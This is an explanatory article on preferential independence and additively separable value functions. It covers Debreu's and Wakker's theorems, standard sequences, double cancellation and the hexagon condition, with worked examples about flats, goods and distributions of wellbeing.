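# Preferential independence and additively separable value: when the value of a whole can be added up from its attributes

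## What does it mean to score an outcome attribute by attribute?

Preferential independence is a condition on rankings of outcomes that have several attributes. A group of attributes satisfies it when the trade-offs within the group don't depend on the levels of the attributes outside it. Economists usually call this condition separability. If every group of attributes satisfies it, and a few further assumptions hold, we can score each outcome with a sum that has one term for each attribute. The economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman and the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. The philosopher John Broome later applied it to ethics, where the things to rank are lives, populations and states of the world.

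Sums of this kind are common in applied work. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 concepts for future systems on 134 attributes. The analysts gave each attribute its own scale and weight, then added up the weighted scores. People who list pros and cons before a decision do much the same thing with fewer attributes.

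### Choosing a flat

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz starts with a tenant choosing between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. The tenant scores the flats on location, size and rent, and B scores higher overall. Then the tenant remembers two more advantages of living in the centre, a short commute and getting up later, and adds a score for each.

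| | Flat A | Flat B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Rent | −3 | −1 |
| **Total on three items** | **−2** | **0** |
| Commute | +1 | −1 |
| Time of getting up | +1 | −1 |
| **Total on five items** | **0** | **−2** |

A now scores higher, though the tenant has learned nothing new about either flat. The central location was good largely because it shortened the commute, so listing both counts one advantage twice, and listing the later alarm clock counts it a third time.

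The obvious diagnosis is that location and commute are not independent, in a sense that concerns how the tenant ranks flats. This differs from logical independence, since no law of logic ties a good location to a short commute. It also differs from a lack of statistical correlation. Central flats tend to cost more, so location and rent are probably quite closely correlated, yet the tenant is right to count both. Stating the relevant kind of independence takes a few definitions.

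### Orderings, value functions and sums

An attribute is a way outcomes differ that may matter to their value, such as the rent of a flat, one person's wellbeing, or wellbeing on one day. We can describe an outcome by listing its level on each attribute. For the tenant, a typical list is (40 m², central, £500). The list has to cover everything that matters, so that the tenant is indifferent between any two flats with the same size, location and rent. Strictly, the outcome is living in the flat, and a full list would include whatever else the tenant cares about, but we assume here that there is nothing else.

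An ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A value function v assigns numbers to outcomes so that v(x) ≥ v(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that every ordering of a finite or countably infinite set of outcomes has a value function. An ordering of a larger set must meet an extra condition to have one, and some orderings that give one consideration absolute priority over another do not meet it.

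Where one value function exists, so do endless others. The only job of the numbers so far is to be higher for outcomes that rank higher, and any increasing transformation (doubling, cubing, taking logarithms of positive numbers) leaves the order as it was. The sizes of the gaps mean nothing yet. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, illustrates this with a consumer of two goods whose value function is x₁ + x₂. Going from (0, 0) to (1.1, 1) raises the value by 2.1, and going from (2, 2) to (3, 3) raises it by 2, so the first step looks bigger. Squaring the function keeps every ranking. But the first step now raises the value by 4.41 and the second by 20. (The notes print 7 for the last figure, a slip that does not affect the point.)

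An additive value function is one of the form

v(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

with one term for each attribute. The number vᵢ(xᵢ) is the subvalue of that attribute at that level. In Schwarz's illustration a size of 40 m² has subvalue 1, a central location 2 and a rent of £500 −1, so the flat scores 2. Adding up does not commit the tenant to caring equally about size, location and rent. Analysts often write a separate weight in front of each term, but the weight can just as well go into the subvalue, which then reflects both how good the level is of its kind and how much that kind of thing matters.

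A subvalue also differs from how welcome a piece of news would be, because it is the contribution of one attribute with the others held fixed. A tenant who hears only that the next flat will measure 200 m² may be dismayed, because a flat that large is probably expensive or far out. The subvalue of 200 m² can still be high, since it doesn't include the tenant's guesses about location and rent. Correlation between attributes therefore doesn't prevent their subvalues from being added.

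An increasing transformation of a value function leaves the ordering unchanged, so an ordering can have an additive value function even if the formula someone first writes down is not a sum. Smith and Dyer consider a person who values a stretch of life by multiplying the quality of health q, the square root of the number of years l, and some increasing function u of yearly consumption c. If all three factors are positive, taking the logarithm of this product gives the sum ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c), which ranks every pair of lives in the same way. The useful question about an ordering is therefore whether any of its value functions is additive, and the answer depends only on the ordering.

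### Preferential independence

Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines a set of attributes as preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of outcomes that differ only in those attributes does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. He notes that Gorman called this condition separability. The definition applies to outcomes without uncertainty; gambles require stronger conditions.

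In symbols, let I be a set of attributes. Write an outcome as (a, r), where a lists the levels of the attributes in I and r lists the levels of the rest. Then I is preferentially independent if, for all a and b,

(a, r) ≽ (b, r) for some r implies (a, s) ≽ (b, s) for every s,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The same r stands on both sides of the first comparison and the same s on both sides of the second. This is easy to miss. Independence of rent does not mean that the tenant prefers any cheaper flat to any dearer one, and nobody would take 5 m² for £499 over 60 m² for £500. It means that the cheaper of two flats wins whenever they agree in size and location.

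For a set of two or more attributes, preferential independence is about trade-offs. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who compares offices by commuting time, the share of clients living nearby, services, size and cost. One small, cheap office with no facilities has a 20-minute commute and 70% of clients close by. The consultant says that raising the share of clients to 78% would make up for five more minutes of travel. If commuting time and client access together are preferentially independent of the other attributes, the same answer holds for a large, expensive, fully serviced office, so the consultant doesn't need to be asked again. When the attributes vary continuously and the value function is smooth, Bergstrom states the same idea in terms of rates. At given amounts of two goods, the rate at which a person will exchange a little of one for a little of the other does not depend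 on the amount of any third good.

His example of a failure has three goods, listed in this order: cars, bicycles and petrol. A commuter would rather drive to work than cycle, and ten gallons of petrol last her the week, so she prefers (1, 0, 10) to (0, 1, 10). Without petrol, the choice is between (1, 0, 0), a car that will not move, and (0, 1, 0), a working bicycle, and she no longer prefers the car. Her ranking of cars against bicycles depends on how much petrol comes with them, so the set {cars, bicycles} is not preferentially independent of petrol.

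No additive value function can fit these preferences, and the reason is short. If there were one, her first preference would mean that

v₁(1) + v₂(0) + v₃(10) > v₁(0) + v₂(1) + v₃(10).

The petrol term is the same on both sides, so the inequality still holds if we replace v₃(10) with v₃(0) on each side, but it now places the immobile car above the bicycle. Different subvalues would not help, since the argument used no particular numbers. Petrol makes a car more useful and does nothing for a bicycle, but in a sum the same amount of petrol adds the same value to both.

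The same cancellation works for any set of attributes, so an additive value function requires every set to be preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. This condition is called mutual preferential independence, or strong separability. Debreu proved the harder converse, that when at least three attributes matter, strong separability and some technical conditions are enough for an additive value function to exist.

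### Weak and strong separability

An ordering is weakly separable if the preference over each single attribute stays the same whatever the levels of the others. For example, a tenant might always prefer a lower rent, other things equal, and likewise a larger flat. Some orderings fail even this weak condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot remark that most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their ranking of the wines reverses with the main course.

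Weak separability does not guarantee that an outcome's value can be added up from its attributes. Schwarz gives the example of a tenant who prefers a 50 m² flat in the centre to a 40 m² flat at the beach when the rent for either is £500, but prefers the beach flat when the rent is £400. These preferences are compatible with weak separability, because the flats in each comparison differ in two attributes, but they violate strong separability, because the tenant's ranking of combinations of size and location changes with the rent.

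Two comparisons don't show whether the tenant's whole ordering could be weakly separable, but it is easy to extend them to an ordering that is. Suppose there are eight flats, one for each combination of two sizes, two locations and two rents, and the tenant ranks every £400 flat above every £500 flat. Within each rent, the order is as follows:

| Rank | At £400 | At £500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 m², beach | 50 m², beach |
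| 2 | 40 m², beach | 50 m², centre |
| 3 | 50 m², centre | 40 m², beach |
| 4 | 40 m², centre | 40 m², centre |

With the other two attributes fixed, the larger flat is always preferred to the smaller, the beach to the centre, and the lower rent to the higher. But no set of subvalues can reproduce the full ranking. The second and third places at £500 require that ten extra square metres add more than the beach does, and the same places at £400 require that they add less. The subvalue of the rent appears in neither requirement, so the two contradict each other.

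A tenant could reasonably have these preferences. Perhaps the higher rent means doing paid work at home in the evenings, which requires space. But the tenant cannot put a fixed number on ten square metres and another on the beach and expect the totals to match these preferences.

Economists also apply weak separability to blocks of attributes. Suppose that a shopper's ranking of baskets of food does not depend on what she has of everything else. Bergstrom proves that her value function can then take the form U(f(food), everything else), where f combines the quantities of all the foods into a single index and U rises with that index. This lets her work out the best way to spend a given food budget before deciding how large the budget should be. But U can otherwise combine the index with everything else in any way, so it need not be a sum.

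### What adding up saves

A person who cares about ten yes-or-no questions faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. If the person's preference ordering has no structure, the value function is a table of up to 1,024 separate numbers. An additive value function needs only 20 subvalues, one for "yes" and one for "no" on each question, and setting every "no" to zero leaves only ten to find. The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. If each of the Air Force study's 134 attributes had allowed just two levels, there would have been about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations but only 268 subvalues.

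Additive scores also work for options nobody has considered yet. Bouyssou and Pirlot make this point against a rival method, in which the consultant trades one attribute off against another until one office is clearly best. That method works well for five offices, but it only produces a recommendation among those five. If a sixth comes on the market, the consultant has to start asking questions again, whereas someone who already has the subvalues can score it at once.

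### Preference and betterness

All the examples so far concern what somebody prefers, but the definitions require only a complete and transitive ranking of lists. "Is better than" can supply such a ranking as well as "is preferred to" can. Schwarz writes in a separate piece that separability is a constraint on the ranking itself, before any numbers are assigned, and that it can apply to moral goodness as much as to what one person finds desirable.

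Broome based *Weighing goods* (1991) on this observation, using techniques that economists had developed for preferences to analyse the structure of good. In the later *Lessons from economics*, Broome defines separability for distributions of wellbeing, treating each person's wellbeing as one attribute. A group of people is separable if the ranking of distributions that differ only in the wellbeing of its members doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. This is the same definition that the car and the bicycle failed, with people in place of goods.

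Preference and betterness are still different relations, and one may satisfy the condition where the other does not. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives an example in which they differ. He prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to giving them a quick swish because he believes it is good for them, but his dentist has hinted that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, he prefers what is worse for him. The word "utility" tends to hide the difference, since economists use it both for numbers that represent preferences and for a person's wellbeing. Broome thinks this double use has done real damage, and he would stop using the word for wellbeing. The term "value function" is neutral between the two kinds of ranking.

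So a proof that strong separability yields a sum holds for both preference and betterness, but either relation may fail to be strongly separable. Experiments can help determine whether preferences are, while for betterness the question is an ethical one and contested. G. E. Moore, for example, held that some wholes, which he called organic unities, differ in value from the sum of the values of their parts.

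## When does independence guarantee that values add up?

Debreu proved that strong separability guarantees an additive value function if the ordering is continuous, the attributes vary without gaps and at least three of them matter. The proof is in Debreu (1983), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a reprint of a paper he circulated in 1959 and published in 1960. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome dates the result to 1954, perhaps confusing it with Debreu's earlier theorem about when an ordering has a continuous value function, additive or not.

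### The theorem

The decision theorist Peter Wakker later proved a slightly more general version, which is the easiest to state. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, assumes that every attribute has a connected range, roughly one without gaps. He also assumes that at least three attributes are essential, which means that the level of each makes a difference to the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes. Under these assumptions, the following statements about an ordering are equivalent:

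1. It is continuous and strongly separable.
2. It has a continuous additive value function.

Wakker states the separability condition one attribute at a time. If two outcomes have the same level of some attribute, changing both to another common level must not change their ranking. Applying this to each shared attribute in turn shows that every set of attributes is preferentially independent, so the condition is equivalent to strong separability.

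Debreu also assumed that each range contains a countable set of levels that come arbitrarily close to all the others, as the fractions do among the real numbers. Wakker dropped this assumption. Topologists call a range with such a set "separable", but this sense of the word is unrelated to separable preferences.

The second statement implies the first by the same cancellation as in the example of the car and the bicycle. If (a, r) and (b, r) differ only in a set I of attributes, then

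v(a, r) − v(b, r) = Σ [vᵢ(aᵢ) − vᵢ(bᵢ)], summing over the attributes in I.

Since r does not appear on the right, the ranking is the same for every r. And the ordering is continuous because v is.

### What continuity and connectedness do

A range is connected if it cannot be split into two separate closed pieces. All the rents from £400 to £1,000 form a connected range, but the two rents £400 and £500 on their own do not.

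The ordering is continuous if, whenever a sequence of outcomes approaches a limit and each of them is at least as good as some fixed outcome y, the limit is at least as good as y too. The same must hold for "at least as bad". Small changes in the attributes therefore can't produce sudden reversals in the ordering.

Orderings that give one attribute absolute priority break this rule. Suppose someone compares lives by health first, by money only if health is equal, and by leisure only if both are equal. They prefer health of 5.1, 5.01, 5.001 and so on, with no money, to health of 5 with £1,000. But at the limit of that sequence, where health is exactly 5 and there is no money, they prefer the life with £1,000.

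This person's ordering is still strongly separable, because the first attribute on which two lives differ settles the comparison and the levels they share don't affect it. But when health and money vary over intervals, no value function, additive or otherwise, can represent the ordering. So strong separability alone doesn't guarantee that values add up. Someone who thinks that no amount of a lesser good can make up for any loss of a greater one can accept strong separability and still reject addition.

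Continuity and connectedness guarantee exact matches. Suppose a flat is worse than flat y with a 60-minute commute but better than y with a 20-minute commute. One set of commuting times makes the flat at least as good as y, and another makes it at most as good. Both sets are closed because the ordering is continuous, and together they cover every commuting time because the ordering is complete. A connected range cannot be split into two nonempty closed sets that don't overlap, so some commuting time belongs to both sets and makes the flat exactly as good as y. This property is called restricted solvability, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

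The restriction matters because unrestricted solvability would mean that a change in one attribute could offset any change in the others, however large. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a firm whose possible investments, including one in software and one in cocaine, differ in expected profit and in their effect on its public image. Under unrestricted solvability, some level of profit would make the cocaine project exactly as attractive as the software project. Restricted solvability requires such a level to exist only if one level of profit would make the cocaine project better than the software project and another would make it worse.

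### Laying out equal steps

The harder half of the theorem is constructing subvalues from a ranking alone. The method resembles measuring length. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe building a scale by placing copies of one rod end to end. This produces a series of equally spaced lengths, like the centimetre marks on a ruler, which they call a standard sequence. Preferences can't be placed end to end, but a fixed change in one attribute can serve as the unit for measuring another.

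Take a tenant who cares only about size, commuting time and rent, and write (30, 60, 900) for a flat of 30 m² with a 60-minute commute and a rent of £900. This is the starting point, and all three of its levels get subvalue 0. For the unit, choose the change from 30 to 36 m². We ask the tenant which shorter commute would be exactly as welcome as the extra space, and then which lower rent would be. Suppose the answers are 50 minutes and £800:

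(36, 60, 900) ~ (30, 50, 900) ~ (30, 60, 800),

where ~ means "is exactly as good as". The levels 36 m², 50 minutes and £800 each get subvalue 1.

To find the second step on the commuting scale, we ask the tenant how much shorter a 50-minute commute must be to match the same six square metres. Suppose the answer is 38 minutes, so that (30, 38, 900) ~ (36, 50, 900). For the second step in size, we use the first commuting step as the unit and ask which larger flat with a 60-minute commute would match (36, 50, 900). Suppose the tenant says 44 m². Both 38 minutes and 44 m² then get subvalue 2.

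The flats (44, 50, 900) and (36, 38, 900) both total 3, so the numbers work only if the tenant is indifferent between them. But we have compared the second step in size only with the first step in commuting time, and the second step in commuting time only with the first step in size. If these were the only two attributes, nothing so far would ensure that the two second steps match each other.

Rent settles the matter, because it gives us a rod that belongs to neither scale:

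- In a 30 m² flat, the tenant finds the drop from 60 to 50 minutes exactly as good as the drop from £900 to £800. By independence, this is also true in a 36 m² flat, so (36, 50, 900) ~ (36, 60, 800). We already know that (44, 60, 900) ~ (36, 50, 900). So going from 36 to 44 m² is worth the same £100 off the rent. Independence again lets us change the commute in both flats, which gives (44, 50, 900) ~ (36, 50, 800).
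- With a 60-minute commute, the extra six square metres are worth £100 off the rent. By independence, they are worth the same with a 50-minute commute, so (36, 50, 900) ~ (30, 50, 800). Since (30, 38, 900) ~ (36, 50, 900), the drop from 50 to 38 minutes is also worth £100 off the rent. Changing the size in both flats gives (36, 38, 900) ~ (36, 50, 800).

Both disputed flats are exactly as good as (36, 50, 800), so they are exactly as good as each other. The same reasoning works for later steps, and we can go on to fill in a table like this one:

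| Subvalue | Size | Commute | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 m² | 60 min | £900 |
| 1 | 36 m² | 50 min | £800 |
| 2 | 44 m² | 38 min | £690 |
| 3 | 55 m² | 20 min | £565 |

The steps are equal in value but not in square metres, minutes or pounds. This tenant needs a larger increase in space each time to get the same improvement.

Flats with equal totals are equally good. For example, at a rent of £800, a 44 m² flat with a 60-minute commute is as good as a 30 m² flat with a 38-minute commute, since both have a total of 3. A flat with a total of 4 is better than one with a total of 3 because each step is an improvement and, by independence, remains an improvement whatever the levels of the other attributes.

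### From steps to a complete scale

The table covers only a few levels, but we can divide the steps between them. To halve the first step, we look for a size and a commuting time that are equally good separately and worth one unit together. Suppose that (33, 60, 900) ~ (30, 55, 900) and (33, 55, 900) ~ (36, 60, 900). Then 33 m² and 55 minutes both have subvalue ½. Further divisions give quarters and eighths, and continuity determines the subvalues of the levels in between.

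The commuting times in the sequence could still bunch up, say at 60, 50, 45, 42½ and so on, without ever getting below 40 minutes. A 30-minute commute would then be infinitely many steps better than a 60-minute one, and no real number could be its subvalue. The Archimedean condition rules this out by requiring that a standard sequence lying between two levels of an attribute have only finitely many steps.

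A continuous ordering meets this condition automatically. In the bunched-up sequence, each shortening of the commute exactly offsets the difference between 30 and 36 m². As the commutes approach 40 minutes, these reductions shrink towards zero, so by continuity the tenant would have to be indifferent between 30 m² and 36 m² flats with a 40-minute commute. But the tenant prefers the larger flat, so the sequence cannot exist.

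A full proof must also deal with sequences that run out at the end of an attribute's range, and join up scales that start from different places. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), an attempt to check a related theorem of Wakker's with the proof checker Lean, had to treat these as separate stages. It goes from standard sequences through the calibration of the separate scales to what it calls "global gluing". The result is conditional, because it still assumes one input linking pairs of attributes.

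Debreu reached the same result by geometry. With the rent fixed at £900, we can map flats with size along one axis and commuting time along the other. Vertical lines join flats of equal size, horizontal lines join flats with equal commutes, and indifference curves join flats that the tenant finds equally good. If an additive value function exists, we can redraw the map with subvalues on the axes, and the indifference curves become parallel straight lines because v₁ + v₂ is constant along each one. So Debreu asked when we can straighten three families of curves into three families of parallel lines. The mathematicians Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke had already found the condition, which is that certain hexagons must close.

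One such hexagon surrounds the flat with 36 m² and a 50-minute commute. Its corners are (36, 60), (30, 50), (30, 38), (36, 38), (44, 50) and (44, 60). Five of its sides lie on the lines and curves by construction. The sixth, from (36, 38) to (44, 50), lies on an indifference curve only if the tenant is indifferent between those two flats, whose comparison had to be settled by rent. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026), which applies the theorem to games between people connected in a network, also notes that the hexagon condition follows from independence when there are three essential attributes but is a separate assumption when there are two. Double cancellation is a condition of this kind.

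The construction is demanding to use in interviews. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that it relies on judgements of exact indifference between imaginary options, and that a mistake about where the first step ends carries over into all later steps. Decision analysts seldom use it, and more often ask people to rate levels directly or to name the level halfway in value between two others, though these methods have a weaker basis in the theory.

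### How much freedom the numbers have

The construction involved two arbitrary choices, the starting flat and the unit. Had we taken the change from 30 to 44 m² as the unit, every subvalue would have been half as large. Had we started from a different flat, each scale would have had its zero somewhere else. Nothing else was up to us. If v₁, …, vₙ and w₁, …, wₙ are subvalues for the same ordering under Debreu's assumptions, then

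wᵢ(xᵢ) = a vᵢ(xᵢ) + bᵢ

for every attribute, with one positive number a for all of them and a separate constant bᵢ for each.

Luce and Suppes call a scale with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, such as temperature, an interval scale. Each of the tenant's three scales has its own zero, but all three share a unit, so we cannot change the unit on just one of them. If we doubled the subvalues for size alone, (36, 60, 900) would score 2 and (30, 50, 900) would still score 1, although the tenant is indifferent between them.

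An attribute's weight therefore depends on how its values are scaled. Analysts often rescale each attribute to run from 0 for the worst available level to 1 for the best, then multiply by a weight. If the flats on offer range from 30 to 55 m² and from £900 to £565, size and rent get equal weights, because both ranges span three units. If the largest flat on offer is only 36 m², the weight of size falls to a third of the weight of rent, though the tenant's preferences haven't changed. Asking whether size is more important than rent makes no sense unless we specify the changes in size and rent being compared. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common and critical mistake to set weights by asking such questions.

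Bergstrom has a short proof of uniqueness for smooth functions that increase in every attribute. Suppose that U = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) and V = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) represent the same ordering. Then V is an increasing function of U, so we can write

v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) = F(u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)).

Differentiate both sides with respect to one attribute, xᵢ:

vᵢ′(xᵢ) = F′(U) uᵢ′(xᵢ).

Now differentiate with respect to a different attribute, xⱼ. The left side does not depend on xⱼ, so its derivative is zero:

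0 = F″(U) uᵢ′(xᵢ) uⱼ′(xⱼ).

Both uᵢ′ and uⱼ′ are positive, so F″ is zero everywhere and F′ is a constant, a. The first derivative is then vᵢ′ = a uᵢ′, and integrating gives vᵢ = a uᵢ + bᵢ.

The proof needs a second attribute, xⱼ, to differentiate by. If there is only one attribute, every increasing transformation is still allowed. With two or more, most transformations produce a value that is no longer a sum of one term per attribute. For example, squaring x₁ + x₂ produces the term 2x₁x₂, which can't be split into a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

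Economists call a scale cardinal if the relative sizes of its intervals mean something, and they have long debated whether preferences can support one. Bergstrom describes the ordinalist view that only the ranking matters and a unit of utility has no meaning. Debreu's theorem adds no information to the ranking, but a ranking of combinations already includes facts about trade-offs that a ranking of single items lacks. When we say that going from 30 to 44 m² is worth twice as much as going from 30 to 36 m², we mean that offsetting the larger increase takes two equal steps in some other attribute, while offsetting the smaller takes one. The ordering of flats determines whether this is true.

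### The algebraic approach

Psychologists reached a similar theorem from a different problem. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensations by counting the smallest differences that people can notice. Luce and Suppes explain that he assumed these differences were equal steps without establishing it. By the 1940s, some physicists and philosophers had concluded that psychologists had no adequate basis for measurement, because they could not combine two sensations the way one can join two rods.

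Combining goods would not solve the problem for preferences either. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If the value of a collection were the sum of the values of its items, adding three pairs of trousers to both sides of the first comparison would make this person prefer the six pairs. An additive value function can still fit these preferences if the attributes are the number of pairs of trousers and the number of jackets. Suppose three pairs of trousers have subvalue 3, six pairs have 4, three jackets have 2, and having none of either has 0. The totals are then 3 against 2 in the first comparison and 5 against 4 in the second. The theorem allows us to add value across attributes without assuming that value adds up within a single attribute.

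In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to derive measurements by comparing pairs that each combine two kinds of quantity. *Fundamental Measurement* presents this as a break with the physicist Norman Campbell's 1920 view that perfect measurement depends on a physical process of addition. Luce and Tukey assumed unrestricted solvability. David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky replaced this assumption with restricted solvability in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

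The algebraic approach replaces continuity and connected ranges with the two properties that the construction uses, solvability and the Archimedean condition. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's statement of the theorem, when restricted solvability holds for every attribute and at least three attributes are essential, an ordering has an additive value function if and only if it is strongly separable and Archimedean. The subvalues are unique except for the choice of a common unit and of a separate zero for each attribute.

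Wakker argues that this version is better than Debreu's, mainly because it covers more cases. Krantz and his colleagues had proved that their assumptions hold whenever Debreu's do, but the reverse is false. For example, if three attributes each take only the levels 1, 2 and 3, and outcomes are ranked by the sum of their levels, every match that restricted solvability requires exists because the levels are evenly spaced, even though there are gaps between them. Restricted solvability also holds if the levels are all the fractions, which still leave gaps. Debreu's theorem covers neither case, because a connected range on which the subvalue is continuous and not constant must contain uncountably many levels.

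Wakker's main result is that if an ordering is continuous, the ranges are connected and at least two attributes are essential, then every additive value function for that ordering is continuous. This removes the one advantage Debreu's version seemed to have, his additional proof that the additive value function is continuous.

To see why, suppose that the subvalue of size jumped from 1 to 1.5, with no values in between, and that some change in rent were worth 0.2. By solvability, some size would offset this change starting from 1.5. Its subvalue would be 1.3, but no size has a subvalue in that gap. So any two different subvalues of rent would have to differ by at least 0.5. The range of rent's subvalue would then be split into separate pieces, which contradicts connectedness.

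Wakker's other argument concerns testing. He describes someone who ranks triples of real numbers but cares only whether each number is negative, zero or positive. A negative, zero or positive number is worth −1, 0 or 1 respectively on each of the first two attributes, and −5, 0 or 5 on the third. The person ranks triples by their totals, except when two triples have equally good third numbers and one has a positive first number and a zero second, while the other has a zero first and a positive second. Their totals are then equal, but the person prefers the triple with the positive first number.

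This ordering is strongly separable and all three attributes are essential, but no additive value function fits it. The person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). An additive value function would therefore have to satisfy

v₁(−1) + v₂(0) = v₁(0) + v₂(−1) and

v₁(1) + v₂(−1) = v₁(−1) + v₂(1).

Adding these equations and cancelling gives v₁(1) + v₂(0) = v₁(0) + v₂(1), so (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would have to be equally good, but the person prefers (1, 0, 0).

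The example also shows that Bergstrom's statement of Debreu's theorem leaves a necessary assumption, continuity, implicit. He assumes that the ordering has a value function and that at least three goods matter, and concludes that it has an additive one if and only if every set of goods is separable. Wakker's ordering has at most 27 grades of outcome, so it has a value function, and it meets the other conditions too. But it isn't continuous, and it has no additive value function.

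Suppose a researcher asks this person to rank all 27 triples made up of −1, 0 and 1. The answers are complete, transitive and consistent with strong separability. They show that no additive value function exists, but they cannot refute continuity on its own, since some continuous ordering agrees with all of them. Continuity combined with the other assumptions therefore has consequences that a finite number of observations can refute.

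Solvability has the same defect, as Wakker acknowledges. He still prefers the algebraic version because its Archimedean condition is purely technical, at least in this setting, which makes it clearer that the hidden content is in solvability. He also finds solvability more intuitive than connectedness, though he offers this only as a personal opinion. The mathematical part of his case is conclusive. The algebraic version also suits attributes with no natural unit of distance, such as one person's wellbeing, because solvability and the Archimedean condition refer only to the ordering.

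Solvability need not hold for every attribute, either. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that two solvable attributes can be enough to extend an additive value function to the rest. For example, a flat either has a garden or doesn't. But if the tenant would pay £900 a month instead of £800 to have a garden, but no more, the garden's subvalue is 1, and independence ensures that it stays 1 whatever the size of the flat or the length of the commute.

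## What changes with only two attributes, or with a few discrete levels?

With only two attributes, independence is too weak to guarantee that values add up. Suppose the tenant cares only about size and commuting time. The only sets we can test are size alone and commuting time alone, so strong separability requires no more than weak separability does. Both conditions require only that the direction of preference on each attribute doesn't depend on the other, so that a larger flat, for example, is better whatever the commute.

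Some views fail even this test, such as the view that happiness is good in people who deserve it and bad in people who don't. But every value function that rises with both attributes passes, however the trade-offs between them vary. We built the tenant's scales by matching steps in size and steps in commuting time to the same reduction in rent, which we can't do when size and commuting time are the only attributes.

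### Double cancellation

An extra condition, double cancellation, does the work that rent did. For all levels of the two attributes,

if (x₁, x₂) ≽ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ≽ (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) ≽ (z₁, y₂).

Every ordering with an additive value function satisfies it. For such an ordering, the two premises mean that

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) and

v₁(y₁) + v₂(z₂) ≥ v₁(z₁) + v₂(x₂).

If we add these inequalities, v₂(x₂) and v₁(y₁) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

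v₁(x₁) + v₂(z₂) ≥ v₁(z₁) + v₂(y₂),

which is the conclusion.

Bergstrom gives an example that violates double cancellation, U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂². This function rises with both goods, so independence holds. It also has two ties, U(1, 1) = U(3, 0) = 3 and U(3, 2) = U(8, 1) = 17. Since each tie counts as "at least as good" in both directions, double cancellation requires (1, 2) and (8, 0) to be equally good. But U(1, 2) = 7 and U(8, 0) = 8. The argument uses only the ranking, so no increasing transformation of U will turn it into a sum.

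We can also see the failure on a map of indifference curves. Put x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, and draw vertical lines at 1, 3 and 8 and horizontal lines at 0, 1 and 2. The lines cross at nine points. Without the worst corner, (1, 0), and the best, (8, 2), the remaining points form a hexagon around (3, 1). Now take a walk from the top left to the bottom right:

1. Start at (1, 2) and go down to (1, 1).
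2. Follow the indifference curve to (3, 0).
3. Go up to (3, 2).
4. Follow the indifference curve to (8, 1).
5. Go down to (8, 0).

If values add up, the two moves down reduce the total value by v₂(2) − v₂(1) and v₂(1) − v₂(0). Together these equal v₂(2) − v₂(0), the amount the move up adds back. Moving along an indifference curve doesn't change the value. So the walk should end on the curve where it started, but in Bergstrom's example it starts at 7 and ends at 8.

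The Thomsen condition requires every such walk to end on the curve where it started. It is double cancellation restricted to exact ties. The hexagon condition from the previous section is weaker still, because it covers only hexagons in which a single indifference curve runs from the top left corner through the centre to the bottom right. If one sloping side of such a hexagon lies on an indifference curve, the other must too. The tenant's hexagon around 36 m² and 50 minutes was of this kind, because its lines marked equal steps on both scales. If the ordering is continuous and both attributes are essential and have no gaps, independence together with any one of the three conditions is enough for an additive value function.

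For smooth functions, Bergstrom gives a quicker test than checking every hexagon. If U = F(v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂)), then F′ cancels out of the ratio of U's two partial derivatives, leaving v₁′(x₁)/v₂′(x₂). The logarithm of the ratio must therefore be a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. For U = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the ratio is (1 + x₂)/(1 + x₁), which passes, and ln U is the sum ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂). In the counterexample, the ratio is (1 + x₂²)/(1 + 2x₁x₂), which fails because the logarithm of the denominator is not a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

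*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, by the computer scientist Christophe Gonzales, gives another example where independence holds but double cancellation fails, the function x₁ + x₂ + min(x₁, x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are the wellbeing of two people, this function adds up their wellbeing and then counts the worse-off person's a second time. Independence holds because a gain for either person always raises the score. But (10, 1) and (4, 4) both score 12, and (4, 8) and (14, 1) both score 16, so double cancellation requires (10, 8) and (14, 4) to tie, when in fact they score 26 and 22.

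With a third person, the same idea violates independence itself. The value is now the sum of all three levels, with the lowest counted twice. If the third person is at 0, levels of (10, 1) for the other two are better than (4, 4). If the third person is at 20, the two options are equally good.

### A few levels each

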